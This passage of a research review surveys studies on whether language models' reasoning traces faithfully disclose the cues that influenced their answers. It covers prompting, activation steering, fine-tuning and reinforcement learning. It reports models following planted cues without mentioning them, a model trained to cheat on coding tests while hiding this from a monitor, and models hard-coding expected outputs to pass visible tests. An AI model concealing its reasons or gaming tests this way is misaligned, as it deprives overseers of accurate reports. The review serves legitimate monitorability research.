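*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) found that training that shortens traces mostly reduced their predictive value, while the shortened traces acknowledged biasing factors about as often as before. Both results are some evidence against Zaman and Srivastava's suggestion that traces leave out cues because they are too short.

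The order of reasoning and answer matters too, since an explanation written after the answer can't have influenced it. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) had models choose between honesty and deception when honesty had a downside. Models forced to answer at once favoured honesty about 80% of the time, and they chose it significantly more often when they had to reason first. However, many traces read like balanced lists of pros and cons, and some ended in a decision to deceive that nothing earlier in the text had led up to. Reasoning first changed the models' choices, but the traces didn't always show why. To find out whether it also improves disclosure, researchers would need to ask the same model the same cued questions in both orders.

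### Telling the model to disclose its influences

The most direct approach is to tell the model to report any cue it sees. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tried this on 11 models with multiple-choice questions, using cues that always pointed to a wrong answer. With an ordinary step-by-step prompt, the models acknowledged 20.7% of the cues. Telling them that researchers were monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference (21.8%). Instructing them to check for hints, suggested answers and metadata, and to say whether they would follow them, raised the figure to 100%. But when the questions contained no cue, the same instruction produced false acknowledgements 68.2% of the time.

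Mehta interprets the 68.2% as false reports, but the counting method can't establish this. A program searched the responses for words such as "hint", "metadata" and "notice", so a model that wrote "I notice no hints here" would count as having reported one. The same problem may inflate the 100%. The 20.7% includes all the questions on which the cue had no effect, so it isn't a disclosure rate.

When asked afterwards, the models said 99.4% of the time that they had noticed the cue. Mehta takes this as evidence that they had deliberately left it out. But the follow-up question mentioned hints and suggested answers, which encourages a yes. Nisbett and Wilson's students similarly became more willing to credit the word pairs once the researchers had suggested them.

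The models' answers are better evidence, because they don't depend on a keyword search. In a further experiment with 220 trials per prompt, the disclosure instruction reduced accuracy from 43.6% to 27.7% and raised the follow rate from 29.5% to 53.2%. The number of cues that models followed silently and admitted only under later questioning fell from 11 to one, but about 52 more answers followed a wrong cue. The questions were not matched between conditions, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the 24-point rise in the follow rate, but probably not all of it.

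Instructing a model to disclose what influenced it is more like asking a person to explain their reasoning than asking them to think aloud. Like a request to explain, the instruction adds material that later reasoning can build on. That material was a useful reason for each move in the Tower of Hanoi experiments but a wrong answer in Mehta's experiment, which makes the worse performance there less surprising.

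Mehta suggests that discussing the cue makes it more salient. The wording may also have contributed, since asking a model whether it will "follow or ignore" a hint implies that following it is acceptable. Researchers could separate these explanations by telling models to name any cue and then disregard it.

Hase and Potts provide better evidence that a prompt can improve disclosure, because their score penalises a trace that leads an observer to infer an influence that wasn't there. They tried four prompts on Qwen3-235B. One asked for generalisable principles, one for an exhaustive account of the reasoning, and one for a trace that met Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness. The fourth described the test itself and asked the model to pass it. The fourth prompt worked best, raising the score by 11.1 points, so the model could to some extent say whether a cue had decided its answer.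 Training the model for the same purpose raised the score by 35.9 points.

They could not try these prompts on gpt-oss-120b, because instructions barely change how that model writes its reasoning.

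## Whether steering a model's activations changes faithfulness

Telling a model to disclose cues may draw its attention to them. Steering doesn't change the prompt, so in principle it could get a model to mention a cue without drawing the model's attention to it.

### How to build a steering vector

Zhang and Viteri built their steering vector by subtracting one average activation from another. Researchers can use the same method for other behaviours, given examples that show the behaviour and examples that don't. They usually record the activations in the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to:

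$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} h^{(\ell)}(x) \; - \; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} h^{(\ell)}(x)$$

Here $P$ is the set of examples that show the behaviour, $N$ is the set that doesn't, and $h^{(\ell)}(x)$ is the model's average activation at layer $\ell$ on example $x$. Anything the two sets share, such as their subject matter, largely cancels out. The researchers then give the model a new question and change its activations at each token $t$ that it writes:

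$$\tilde{h}^{(\ell)}_t = h^{(\ell)}_t + \alpha \, \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Dividing $v$ by its length means that $\alpha$ alone sets the strength. If the two averages were (3, 1) and (1, 1), $v$ would be (2, 0). Its length is 2, so setting $\alpha$ to 5 would add (5, 0) at every token. Real activations have thousands of numbers rather than two.

Steering a model too strongly damages its output. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), the benefit of steering rose with strength to a maximum, then collapsed at roughly twice the best strength. The paper uses "faithfulness" in a different sense, to mean whether a model sticks to a document it has been given.

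A steering vector's effect depends on which examples researchers contrast to build it. Contrasting step-by-step answers with immediate answers gives a vector that makes a model reason. Contrasting traces that mention a cue with traces that omit it gives one that may make the model mention cues more often. Contrasting questions that the model answers "yes" with questions it answers "no" gives one that changes the answer.

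### Vectors that make a model reason

*Improving Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models via Representation Engineering* (2025) reports that Pythia and Mistral models performed better on an inductive task, a deductive task and GSM8K when vectors built from contrasting prompts were added to their middle layer. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking General Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, found that models represent long reasoning as a general capability, clearly distinct from ordinary short traces. Transferring it to a new subject also required representations specific to that subject.

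A single direction can hold very little information about how to solve a maths problem, so these gains suggest that the models already had much of the ability and the vector brought it out. Venhoff's group interpret their success in steering base models the same way.

These results measure performance, so they don't show whether the resulting traces are faithful. The same is true of newer work by Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026), *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance*. They steered Qwen3 models, when the models' uncertainty was high, towards the kind of step a judge model had counted as progress. This raised the smallest model's accuracy on the 2025 AIME from 33% to 41%. To measure faithfulness, researchers would have to run truncation and cue tests on steered and prompted traces from the same model.

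In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) estimated how much each step of a trace contributes to the answer and found that only a small subset had much effect. In a summary of the work, they suggest that models encode "thinking" as something researchers can steer along a single direction. If so, steering might make a model use more of what it writes, which is a different goal from making it mention a cue.

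### Vectors that make a trace mention the cue

Ley and colleagues made the first attempt to steer for faithfulness, with little success, by editing the activations of Llama 3 8B. They trained a simple classifier on each attention head (a part of a layer that moves information between tokens) to predict whether a trace would score above the median on the truncation test. They then shifted the activations of the two, four or eight most predictive heads in the "faithful" direction. Faithfulness rose only marginally and accuracy fell. The best heads and strengths also differed between datasets. The study tested whether the trace influences the answer, whereas more recent research mostly tests whether the trace discloses what influenced the answer.

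In *Probing and Steering Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness in Language Models*, Occhipinti, Abate and Schoots (2026) had better results with models trained to reason. They found that directions in the middle-to-late layers partly encode faithfulness and that steering along them recovered up to 46% of monitorability, with collateral effects below 5%. Vectors built from artificial traces worked about as well as those built from the model's own traces.

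In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) tested whether this kind of steering works across models, cues and datasets. They used Gemma-3 4B, Gemma-3 12B and Qwen-3.5 9B, and planted four cues that each pointed to a wrong answer: a Stanford professor's opinion, an answer in the metadata, a hint for exploiting the grader, and an unethical insider tip. The questions came from MMLU (exams in many subjects), GPQA (graduate-level science) and BBH (varied reasoning tasks), with 129 to 165 test questions in each setting.

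They built steering vectors in four ways. One contrasted the model's own traces that mentioned the cue with those that didn't, and another made the same contrast with templated text. The other two optimised a vector to make a chosen sentence more probable. In one of these, the sentence was a general resolution to consider the hints in the problem that named no particular cue.

Steering reliably increased mentions of the cue only in Gemma-3 12B. With the professor cue, the gain was 26 percentage points on MMLU, 10 on BBH and 6 on GPQA. The other two models barely changed in most settings. Success in this one larger model is weak evidence that steering depends on model size.

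Where steering worked, the vector's origin hardly mattered. On MMLU, all four methods produced gains of 24 to 28 points. A vector built from one cue or dataset also worked about as well on another as a vector built for the second one. Across datasets, a transferred vector's effect correlated 0.97 with that of the target setting's own vector, but only 0.22 with the transferred vector's effect in its original setting. The 0.97 is somewhat inflated because both measurements used the same test questions. When Nguyen and colleagues measured the two effects on separate halves of the questions, the correlation dropped to 0.75, partly because the smaller samples were noisier.

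These gains are hard to compare with the 46% that Occhipinti's group report, because they counted recovery only among traces that were unfaithful before steering. Nguyen's group subtract the traces that stopped mentioning the cue from those that started:

$$\Delta_{\text{ack}} = \frac{n_{\text{started}} - n_{\text{stopped}}}{n}$$

Steering's recovery rate can be much higher than its net gain. For Gemma-3 12B on GPQA with the professor cue, 45% of the original traces omitted the cue. Steering made 22% of all traces start mentioning it, a recovery rate of about 49%, but 16% stopped mentioning it, so the net gain was only 6 points. Occhipinti et al. kept collateral effects much lower, though 46% was their best result, not a typical one.

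### Did steering change the report or the decision?

A trace that mentions a cue more often isn't necessarily more faithful. Steering might make the cue more salient to the model, so that the model follows it more often and reports doing so. The trace would then accurately describe a decision that steering had altered, an effect psychologists would call reactivity.

To check for this, Nguyen's group also measured the follow rate, which is how often the model gave the cued answer, and the concealment rate, which is the share of those answers whose trace didn't mention the cue. Neither rate is enough by itself. Suppose a model follows a cue on ten questions and conceals it on five of them. If steering makes it openly follow the cue on ten more, the concealment rate falls from 50% to 25%, but five cases are still concealed and the model makes more mistakes. A lower concealment rate is an improvement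 only if the follow rate stays about the same.

| Model and setting | Traces mentioning the cue | Follow rate | Concealment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B, GPQA, all cues | 52% → 51% | 63% → 64% | 39% → 40% |
| Qwen-3.5 9B, GPQA, all cues | 47% → 48% | 41% → 41% | 46% → 41% |
| Gemma-3 12B, GPQA, all cues | 47% → 54% | 71% → 70% | 48% → 42% |
| Gemma-3 12B, GPQA, professor | 55% → 62% | 66% → 62% | 39% → 37% |
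| Gemma-3 12B, MMLU, professor | 62% → 89% | 32% → 35% | 31% → 5% |

The MMLU result is the most impressive. With 160 questions, these rates imply that the number of concealed cues fell from about 16 to three, while the number of answers that followed a cue rose only from about 51 to 56. Mehta's disclosure instruction, by contrast, raised the follow rate by 24 points. The two studies used different models and questions, so they can't show whether steering works better than prompting, but the MMLU result does show that disclosure can increase without a large increase in how often the model follows the cue.

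The same figures show that steering was not very selective. It added about 43 mentions of the professor on MMLU, but roughly 25 of them were in traces whose answer did not follow the professor. On GPQA, almost all the added mentions were in such traces. These traces can be accurate if they mention the professor and then reject the suggestion, but they mislead the reader in a new way if they imply that the professor affected the answer when he didn't. The judge model recorded only whether a trace mentioned the cue, so the results don't distinguish these cases. Hase and Potts's score would help distinguish them.

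The follow rate could also stay the same while individual answers change, if as many move towards the cue as away from it. Steering evidently changed some answers on MMLU, since accuracy fell by seven points. Counting the answers that changed would be a stricter test.

A bigger concern is that the direction of the vector may not have mattered. The vectors from the two optimisation methods were almost at right angles to those from the other two, yet all four had similar effects. Several distinct directions may produce the same behaviour, or steering this strongly in almost any direction may make Gemma-3 12B mention more of what is in the prompt. Steering in random directions would test the second explanation, but Nguyen's group don't list that experiment. On MMLU, 29% of traces started mentioning the cue and only 3% stopped, which makes pure noise unlikely but doesn't rule out a general tendency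 to write more about the prompt.

The researchers acknowledge two other weaknesses. They chose a separate layer for each setting using a classifier that overfitted its training data, so the difference between MMLU and GPQA may partly reflect the layer. They also relied on one judge model, gpt-5-nano, without checking it against human readers. This is a risk because Zaman and Srivastava's judge did poorly on individual traces.

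Unlike training, steering leaves a model's weights unchanged, so it avoids the risk that optimising traces or answers will make the traces conceal the reasons for the model's answers.

### Reading the answer before the trace

Steering can also test whether a trace is post-hoc. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) used it on five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no question, such as whether a sentence about sport was plausible.

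The researchers recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the trace began. They subtracted the average activations for questions the model went on to answer "no" from the average for those it answered "yes", which gave a direction. They scored each new question by how closely its activations pointed in that direction. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" question scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" question, so guessing gives 0.5. The table averages their results over the five models.

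| Task | AUC before the trace | Gain in accuracy from a trace |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 1.00 | +1 point |
| Judging social behaviour | 1.00 | 0 points |
| Judging sentences about sport | 0.91 | +9 points |
| Logical deduction | 0.75 | +10 points |

Cox and colleagues note that the answer was hardest to predict on logical deduction, where they expected models to work it out in the trace. The link between how hard an answer is to predict and how much the trace helps is weaker than this suggests, because traces helped almost as much on the sport questions, whose answers were much easier to predict.

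An answer that can be predicted early may not be settled. If a sentence puts an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima, the model may represent something like "impossible" as soon as it has read the sentence, and then use that in its reasoning. Cox and colleagues accept that their directions probably capture concepts of this kind. They also found that a misleading trace could override the early answer. It changed between 52% and 78% of answers about anachronisms, whereas replacing the trace with dots changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task.

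They next added the "yes" or "no" direction at every token while the model wrote. This often reversed correct answers, and did so more often than adding random vectors of the same size. The traces also changed. In one example, a model that had correctly answered a question about Lionel Messi wrote that he was a basketball player, and gave the wrong answer that followed from this. In another, the model correctly restated that limes were the cheapest fruit, then concluded that "limes is the cheapest" was implausible.

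The first kind of trace looks like a justification invented for an answer the model already had. But steering could equally have caused the false statement about Messi, which then led the model to the answer. Cox and colleagues argue against this using the second kind, in which the answer changed although the reasoning did not support it. Their argument is incomplete because steering continued while the model wrote its final answer and may have changed that word directly. Stopping the steering just before the final answer would separate the two explanations.

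Many of the steered traces were also incoherent. The researchers checked their judge model on a random sample of 200, of which it first classified 108 as having false statements and a conclusion that didn't follow from them. Only 47 had false statements that supported the answer, and 40 had true statements that didn't support it. A related paper, *Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs on multiple-choice question answering tasks*, reports that steering produced invented justifications in three model families, and that post-hoc reasoning was less common on step-by-step mathematics.

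The result was much weaker in gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model trained to reason. Its answers were harder to predict before the trace on every task except anachronisms, where the AUC was still above 0.9. Even on anachronisms, steering reversed hardly more answers than random vectors did. Cox and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made the model's answers depend more on its trace, which would fit the dependence view. A longer trace might also give the model more chances to recover from steering, or the direction they found might predict the answer without helping to cause it. They tested only one reasoning model, and it differs from the Gemma and Qwen models in much more than reinforcement learning.

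## Whether fine-tuning on written reasoning makes a model use and disclose it

Unlike prompting and steering, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes a model's weights, so it can alter how the model produces its answers as well as how it writes about them. If SFT improves faithfulness, editing the model's trace should change its answer more often than before fine-tuning, or its traces should more often mention the cues that affected its answers.

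### What imitation rewards

For a question $x$ and a written solution $o$, made up of a trace and then an answer, SFT raises the sum that *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) gives as the standard objective:

$$\log p(o \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(o_t \mid x, o_1, \ldots, o_{t-1})$$

If the solution has 300 tokens and the answer takes up two of them, 298 of the terms in this sum concern the trace. The other two still matter for faithfulness, because the model predicts the answer with the trace in its context. The last line of a worked solution usually reveals the answer, so the model can predict the answer well by learning to read it off the trace. That would make the answer depend on the trace, or at least on its final steps.

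The loss terms for the trace, by contrast, reward the model only for matching the words of the written solutions, however it gets its answer. The model therefore learns to mention a cue only if the people or models that wrote those solutions did.

Some evidence suggests that SFT partly teaches style. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026), an audit of distillation on medical questions, cites earlier work in which distillation still helped when researchers shuffled the traces, cut them down to a few key tokens or put them after the answer. A model can't use an explanation that comes after its answer to reach that answer, so some of the benefit must have another source.

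*Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters reasoned better after SFT on model-written traces that all ended in wrong answers. These traces often helped more than correct solutions written by people. The paper gives two possible explanations: model-written text is closer, largely in style, to what the trained model would write anyway, and wrong solutions often contain correct steps. Both papers are mainly about performance, so they don't establish whether the models used the reasoning they wrote.

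An older experiment suggests what can happen when fine-tuning examples leave out the reasoning. In *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on medical, common-sense and maths questions, with written steps only in the maths examples. They then cut the models' traces short, as Lanham's group had, after 25%, 50% or 75% of the steps.

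After training on common-sense questions or one of the medical sets, Llama's answer generally changed less often, so its trace had less influence. Results for the two GPT models barely changed. In one example, the fine-tuned Llama repeatedly wrote that a patient's eye pain was serious and needed immediate attention, so cutting the trace short would remove almost no information. Llama's traces had more influence after training on the maths solutions, but the cause could be the subject rather than the written steps.

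### How much distilled models rely on their traces

Lewis-Lim and colleagues compared three instruction-tuned chat models, two models with further reinforcement learning for reasoning, and three models distilled from DeepSeek's R1. The questions covered common sense, inference from short stories, law-school admission tests and graduate-level science. They mostly chose question sets where earlier work had found that traces helped little.

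They recorded the answer each model would give immediately and compared it with the answer it gave after a trace. The distilled models changed their answer in 65% of cases, the instruction-tuned models in 25% and the reinforcement-learning models in 24%. To see when the change happened, Lewis-Lim's group also asked for an answer after each step of the trace and recorded the model's confidence in what would become its final answer:

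$$c_i = p(\text{final answer} \mid \text{question}, r_1, \ldots, r_i)$$

Here $r_1$ to $r_i$ are the steps so far. The instruction-tuned models' confidence was usually flat from the start, except on hard questions such as those in the graduate science set. The distilled models' confidence rose clearly, often jumping near the end of the trace. Qwen3-32B mostly resembled the instruction-tuned models, while QwQ-32B's confidence shifted more even when its answer stayed the same.

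These results suggest that imitation made the distilled models depend on their traces, but the models' accuracy without a trace suggests that the results may have a less interesting explanation. The table shows results for CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question. The disclosure columns give the share of answers that switched to the option a cue suggested and whose trace credited the cue, adjusted for switches expected by chance.

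| Model | Further training | Accuracy without → with a trace | Disclosed professor | Disclosed metadata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Instruction tuning | 87% → 86% | 2% | 1% |
| Qwen3-32B | Reinforcement learning | 85% → 84% | 40% | 68% |
| QwQ-32B | Reinforcement learning | 84% → 87% | 42% | 72% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Distillation | 19% → 86% | 33% | 41% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Distillation | 20% → 66% | 42% | 2% |
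| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Distillation | 20% → 71% | 34% | 7% |

Without a trace, the distilled models were guessing. For R1-Distill-Qwen-32B to go from 19% without a trace to 86% with one, at least 67% of its answers had to change. On the law-school reading questions, the same model scored 86% with or without a trace. The request for an immediate answer probably didn't work properly on some of the question sets, since a model that reads legal-exam passages that well is unlikely to know nothing about everyday life. Lewis-Lim's group does report that the distilled models usually started out more uncertain, but the same problem with the request could explain this.

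The 24% for reinforcement learning is also an average of widely different results. On the law-school logic puzzles, a trace raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 32% to 89% and QwQ-32B's from 40% to 93%. The groups differ in model size as well, since both reinforcement-learning models have 32 billion parameters and two of the three distilled models have 7 or 8 billion.

The disclosure figures are more informative about imitation. The distilled models credited the professor about as often as the reinforcement-learning models did, and far more often than the instruction-tuned ones, so SFT can pass on a habit of disclosure. But the two smaller distilled models almost never credited the metadata. The professor cue ended with "What do you think?", which invites a response, and the metadata contained no such invitation. These models may have learned to discuss what a user tells them rather than to report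 what affected their answer.

The mismatches Lewis-Lim's group found between influence and disclosure also differed by type of model. Distilled models such as R1-Distill-Qwen-7B often reached a cued answer through their traces without crediting the cue, while the reinforcement-learning models credited cues that pointed to answers they already favoured before the trace began. The result for the distilled models is harder to interpret, because a model that is guessing before its trace starts with low confidence in any answer.

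A later comparison fits the same pattern. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) measured how often models acknowledged a hint that had changed their answer to a graduate science question. Qwen3-8B did so 89.4% of the time and the distilled DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B 54.3%. But hiding the trace while the model answered had a larger effect on the distilled model. Jia's group treat this as a fault in the measure, because they expected the model that disclosed more to depend more on its trace. The distilled model may instead have relied more on its trace while disclosing less. The two models differ in many ways besides distillation, so the comparison is only suggestive.

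### Teaching a model to credit the cue

Ordinary worked solutions rarely contain cues for a model to disclose, so several groups have written training examples that do. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways such training can work. It can leave the model's behaviour unchanged but make the trace show the reasons for it, which they call revelation, or it can change both the behaviour and the trace, which they call replacement.

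Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) developed verbalisation fine-tuning in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They found questions on which a cue changed Llama 3.1 8B's answer but went unmentioned in its reasoning trace. For each question, they took the trace Llama had written when the cue was absent and had Claude 4 Sonnet edit it as little as possible to cite the cue as a reason for the answer and end in the cued answer. They then fine-tuned Llama on these edited traces, along with examples in which it had ignored a cue or seen none.

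The edited trace describes a decision the model never put in those words. In one example, Llama's original reasoning concluded that a state law was unconstitutional. The edited version refers to Llama's first response, which favoured a different option, and reinterprets the law to fit that option. Llama may have followed the cue without considering the correct answer, so the training teaches it to give a plausible account of the cue's influence rather than a record of it.

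To see whether the habit would last, Turpin's group then trained the model by reinforcement learning with a faulty reward. On 90% of the questions, a cue pointed to a wrong answer and the model earned a reward for giving that answer. They compared this with ordinary reinforcement learning and with the method Chua's group had used to train models to ignore cues. The figures are averages over five cues that did not appear in the fine-tuning.

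| Training before the faulty reward | Disclosure before → after the faulty reward | Answers that secretly followed the cue afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% → 11% | 88% |
| Ignoring cues | 4% → 1% | 99% |
| Verbalisation fine-tuning | 43% → 94% | 6% |

All three models ended up following the cue nearly every time, so verbalisation fine-tuning made the behaviour visible but did not prevent it. Even when three cues were also left out of the reinforcement learning, the model disclosed them 74% of the time.

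The 43% is better evidence than the 94% that the model can tell when a cue has affected it. Before the faulty reward, the model wrongly claimed to have used a held-out cue in only about 3% of the cases where its answer didn't depend on the cue. Turpin's group averaged the rates of correct disclosure and correct silence, so guessing would score 50%. The model scored 68% at first and peaked at 77% during reinforcement learning, then fell to 57% as it came to disclose the cue almost every time, whether or not the cue had affected its answer. A model that always follows cues and always says so is easy to monitor, but its statements no longer depend on whether the cue affected a particular answer.

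The disclosures also became less useful after reinforcement learning. Most only noted a hint that the answer was C, whereas after fine-tuning most had given both the cued answer and the one the reasoning supported. Some traces for questions without a cue contained similar language, such as a claim to favour one of the first options. Turpin's group couldn't tell whether such claims were invented or described a real bias. They also acknowledge that the held-out cues were fairly similar to the two used in training.

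### Rewarding traces that predict the model's answer

Hase and Potts deal with false claims more directly in counterfactual simulation training. An observer model sees a cued question, the trace and the answer, and predicts what the model would say without the cue. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its own trace until the observer gets it right, with up to ten attempts. Training then makes the successful trace and its answer, $(r^+, y^+)$, more probable and the unsuccessful pair, $(r^-, y^-)$, less probable. Leaving out a small constant for numerical stability, the loss for a question $x$ is

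$$L = -R \log p(r^+, y^+ \mid x) - 0.4\,R \log\left(1 - p(r^-, y^- \mid x)\right)$$

The weight $R$ is larger when the trace changes what an observer would have predicted from the answer alone, whether it corrects or misleads the observer. The model gains nothing from false claims, because they mislead the observer.

On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the observer detected 87% of cue effects after training, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%. A model that recited disclosures at random could not produce this result. An observer that saw only the question and answer did no better after training, so the improvement came from the traces. The more natural interpretation is therefore that the traces reveal the cues' effects.

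In one example, a woman ate her husband's last doughnut after he had said he was saving it. The user asks whether this was morally unacceptable and suggests that it wasn't. Before training, gpt-oss-120b called it a minor offence and agreed with the user. After training, it wrote that the act was inconsiderate and that it would normally answer yes, but would adjust its answer to the user's opinion. Without the suggestion, the model did answer yes, as the new trace predicted.

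The example also shows why it is hard to prove that training revealed reasoning the model was already doing. The model may have gone straight to the user's answer before training, and may only now work out its own answer before deferring to the user. Hase and Potts did not delete or edit the new traces to see whether the answers depended on them.

Hase and Potts also compared their method with verbalisation fine-tuning on gpt-oss-120b. Their method produced an improvement of 27 points, compared with 5 for verbalisation fine-tuning. Rewriting traces also worked better than reinforcement learning on the same observer's judgements, scoring 81% on unfamiliar cues compared with about 67%. Reinforcement learning lengthened the average trace from 137 words to 187, while rewriting left it at 133, so disclosure evidently doesn't require longer traces.

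Even when Hase and Potts trained Qwen3-235B directly on cues against an option, such as a comment marking it as incorrect, the model hardly got better at disclosing them. It learned the training examples perfectly, but its score on new questions rose only from 53% to 57%, compared with a rise from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an option. This difference would be surprising if training had given the model a general ability to notice what affected its answer.

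The results on more general related questions support the same conclusion. Traces became slightly more helpful on two of the five question sets. On two others, the traces did not become more informative, but the observer's accuracy rose even without them, which means the model's answers had become more predictable.

In another experiment, they put the cue only in the related question, so the model had to say in advance how it would respond to a cue it couldn't see. It wrote about one of the training cues, apparently at random. No model could have passed this test reliably, but the result shows that the training ties disclosure closely to a list of familiar cues. For those cues, disclosure transfers well between subjects. After training on general exam questions, gpt-oss-20b improved by 28 to 47 points on three other question sets.

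### Making the answer depend on the trace

None of these methods directly trains a model to use its trace. Jia's group tried to do this by changing how reinforcement learning updates the weights, without changing the reward. Their method shows what a change in the model's computation would look like, though it does not use imitation.

In one variant, the answer tokens can't use the question during the update, so the model has to predict its answer from the trace alone. In another, called CoT Gradient, only the token positions in the trace contribute directly to the weight changes. Both are meant to strengthen the route from question to trace to answer relative to the direct route from question to answer.

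One study trained Gemma 3 1B on arithmetic problems that came with a professor's guess, which was correct 75% of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model increasingly followed wrong guesses, but its traces seldom contained the guessed number. All the modified training methods made the number appear much more often. This doesn't show that the traces attributed the number to the professor, because a trace that includes the model's answer will contain the guessed number whenever the model follows the guess.

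A further test is more convincing. The researchers changed the guessed number either in the trace or in the question and measured how much the probabilities of different answers shifted. If $T$ is the shift from changing the trace and $Q$ the shift from changing the question, their score is

$$\frac{T - Q}{T + Q}$$

A score of 1 means that only the trace matters, and −1 means that only the question does. Scores became increasingly negative during ordinary reinforcement learning but stayed near or above zero with CoT Gradient and the two methods that block the direct route. Under these three methods, the model learned to take the number from its trace, so training changed its computation as well as its wording.

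That change did not stop the models from cheating. When Gemma 3 4B had to repair faulty programs, every method taught it to write tables of the expected outputs to pass the visible tests. Its traces almost never revealed this after ordinary reinforcement learning, but they often contained the table after training with CoT Gradient.

Jia's group also trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics without hints, then tested it with wrong hints. Models trained with CoT Gradient and with ordinary reinforcement learning followed these hints about equally often. Explicit acknowledgements became rarer under ordinary reinforcement learning but held steady under CoT Gradient. Implicit acknowledgements reached about 90%, although these may again include traces that only state the hinted answer. Neither model had seen hints in training, so practice in reporting them can't explain the difference.

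### Training for monitorability in general

Anwar and colleagues tried to make traces more informative without specifying what they should disclose. For each question, the model writes several pairs of a trace $z$ and an output $o$. The reward compares the probability of an output after its own trace with its average probability after all $n$ traces for that question:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\log p(o_i \mid x, z_i) - \log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} p(o_i \mid x, z_k)\right)\right]$$

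Dividing by the output's length, $|o_i|$, puts short and long outputs on the same scale. Suppose a one-token answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.2 after the only other trace. The average is 0.5, so the reward is log(0.8/0.5), or about 0.47. If the traces are interchangeable, the reward is zero. A penalty for changing what the model outputs after a given trace discourages it from developing a private code.

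The researchers tested this on a Qwen2.5-7B model they had already trained to cheat on programming tests while hiding it from a monitor. The share of solutions that cheated fell from 86.3% to 26.6%, and the share of those that the monitor caught rose from 1.4% to 37.4%. Undetected cheating therefore fell from about 85% of solutions to about 17%. It would still have fallen to about 26% if the detection rate had stayed at 1.4%, so most of the improvement came from the model cheating less often. An experiment that swapped traces between the old and new models supports this. The new model did better mostly because it wrote better traces, and the old model could already produce correct code when given them.

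The traces' influence on the answer grew less in models that researchers had not deliberately damaged. Anwar's group measured how many traces contained at least one passage that noticeably changed the probability of the final answer. For gpt-oss-20b on ethical questions with a cue, the share rose from 24% to 32%, but the traces grew from about 35 sentences to 78, and the influential passages became a smaller part of the text. The reward also doesn't require the trace to give reasons, and a trace can become a better predictor of the answer just by stating it earlier or more clearly.

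Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, trained models specifically to explain how added information or pressure affected them. They compared three training methods. In the SFT version, a copy of the model received private guidance to describe these effects, and the model learned to reproduce the copy's responses without the guidance. The other two versions used reinforcement learning or token-by-token feedback from the guided copy. Testing each method with three task models and three monitors gave 27 comparisons. The main score, which combines detection with avoiding false alarms, rose in all 27, by up to 30.5 points.

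That score may overstate how much the monitor catches, because a model may follow a cue to an answer it would have given anyway. Suppose a cue raises the share of a certain answer from 20% to 50%, and the monitor flags 70% of those answers. Out of 100 responses, 50 give the answer, at least 30 of them because of the cue, and the monitor flags 35. If exactly 30 depended on the cue, the monitor could have caught anywhere from 15 to all 30 of them. Fu's group therefore also calculated a score based on the lower limit. This score rose in 26 of the 27 comparisons, but they say that even this doesn't establish better faithfulness.

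Fu and colleagues' reinforcement learning also rewards the model for changing its behaviour. The model earns four points for following the added pressure and saying so, and nothing for ignoring it. In the SFT version, the guided copy can also describe rejecting the pressure. Fu and colleagues did not give the methods equal amounts of data or compute, so the larger gains that reinforcement learning sometimes produced don't show that it teaches disclosure better.

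## Whether rewarding correct answers ties the answer to the trace or loosens it

Fu's group rewarded models for explaining how added pressure had influenced them. Most reinforcement learning for reasoning rewards correct answers and does not directly reward what the trace says. According to the dependence view, this makes the answer rely more on the trace. According to the free-trace view, it can make the answer rely less on the trace. Researchers have looked for evidence by comparing finished models and by following a single model as it trains.

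### The sixteen-model comparison

The main evidence for the dependence view is Basu and Chakraborty's comparison of 16 models. They classify three of the models as trained to reason by reinforcement learning, and found that removing a reasoning step changed those models' answers far more often than most of the others'. They attribute the difference to this kind of training.

The labels are not very reliable. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) lists the training methods of 12 open models, including two that Basu and Chakraborty also tested. The table combines that list with the full model names in Basu and Chakraborty's methods section.

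| Model | Group in the comparison | Training for reasoning | Necessity, sentiment | Sufficiency, sentiment | Necessity, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | Reinforcement learning | Distillation | 39.8% | 44.3% | 91.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | Reinforcement learning | Distillation | 35.6% | 40.0% | 92.5% |
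| MiniMax-M2.5 | General-purpose | Reinforcement learning | 37.1% | 60.7% | 28.4% |
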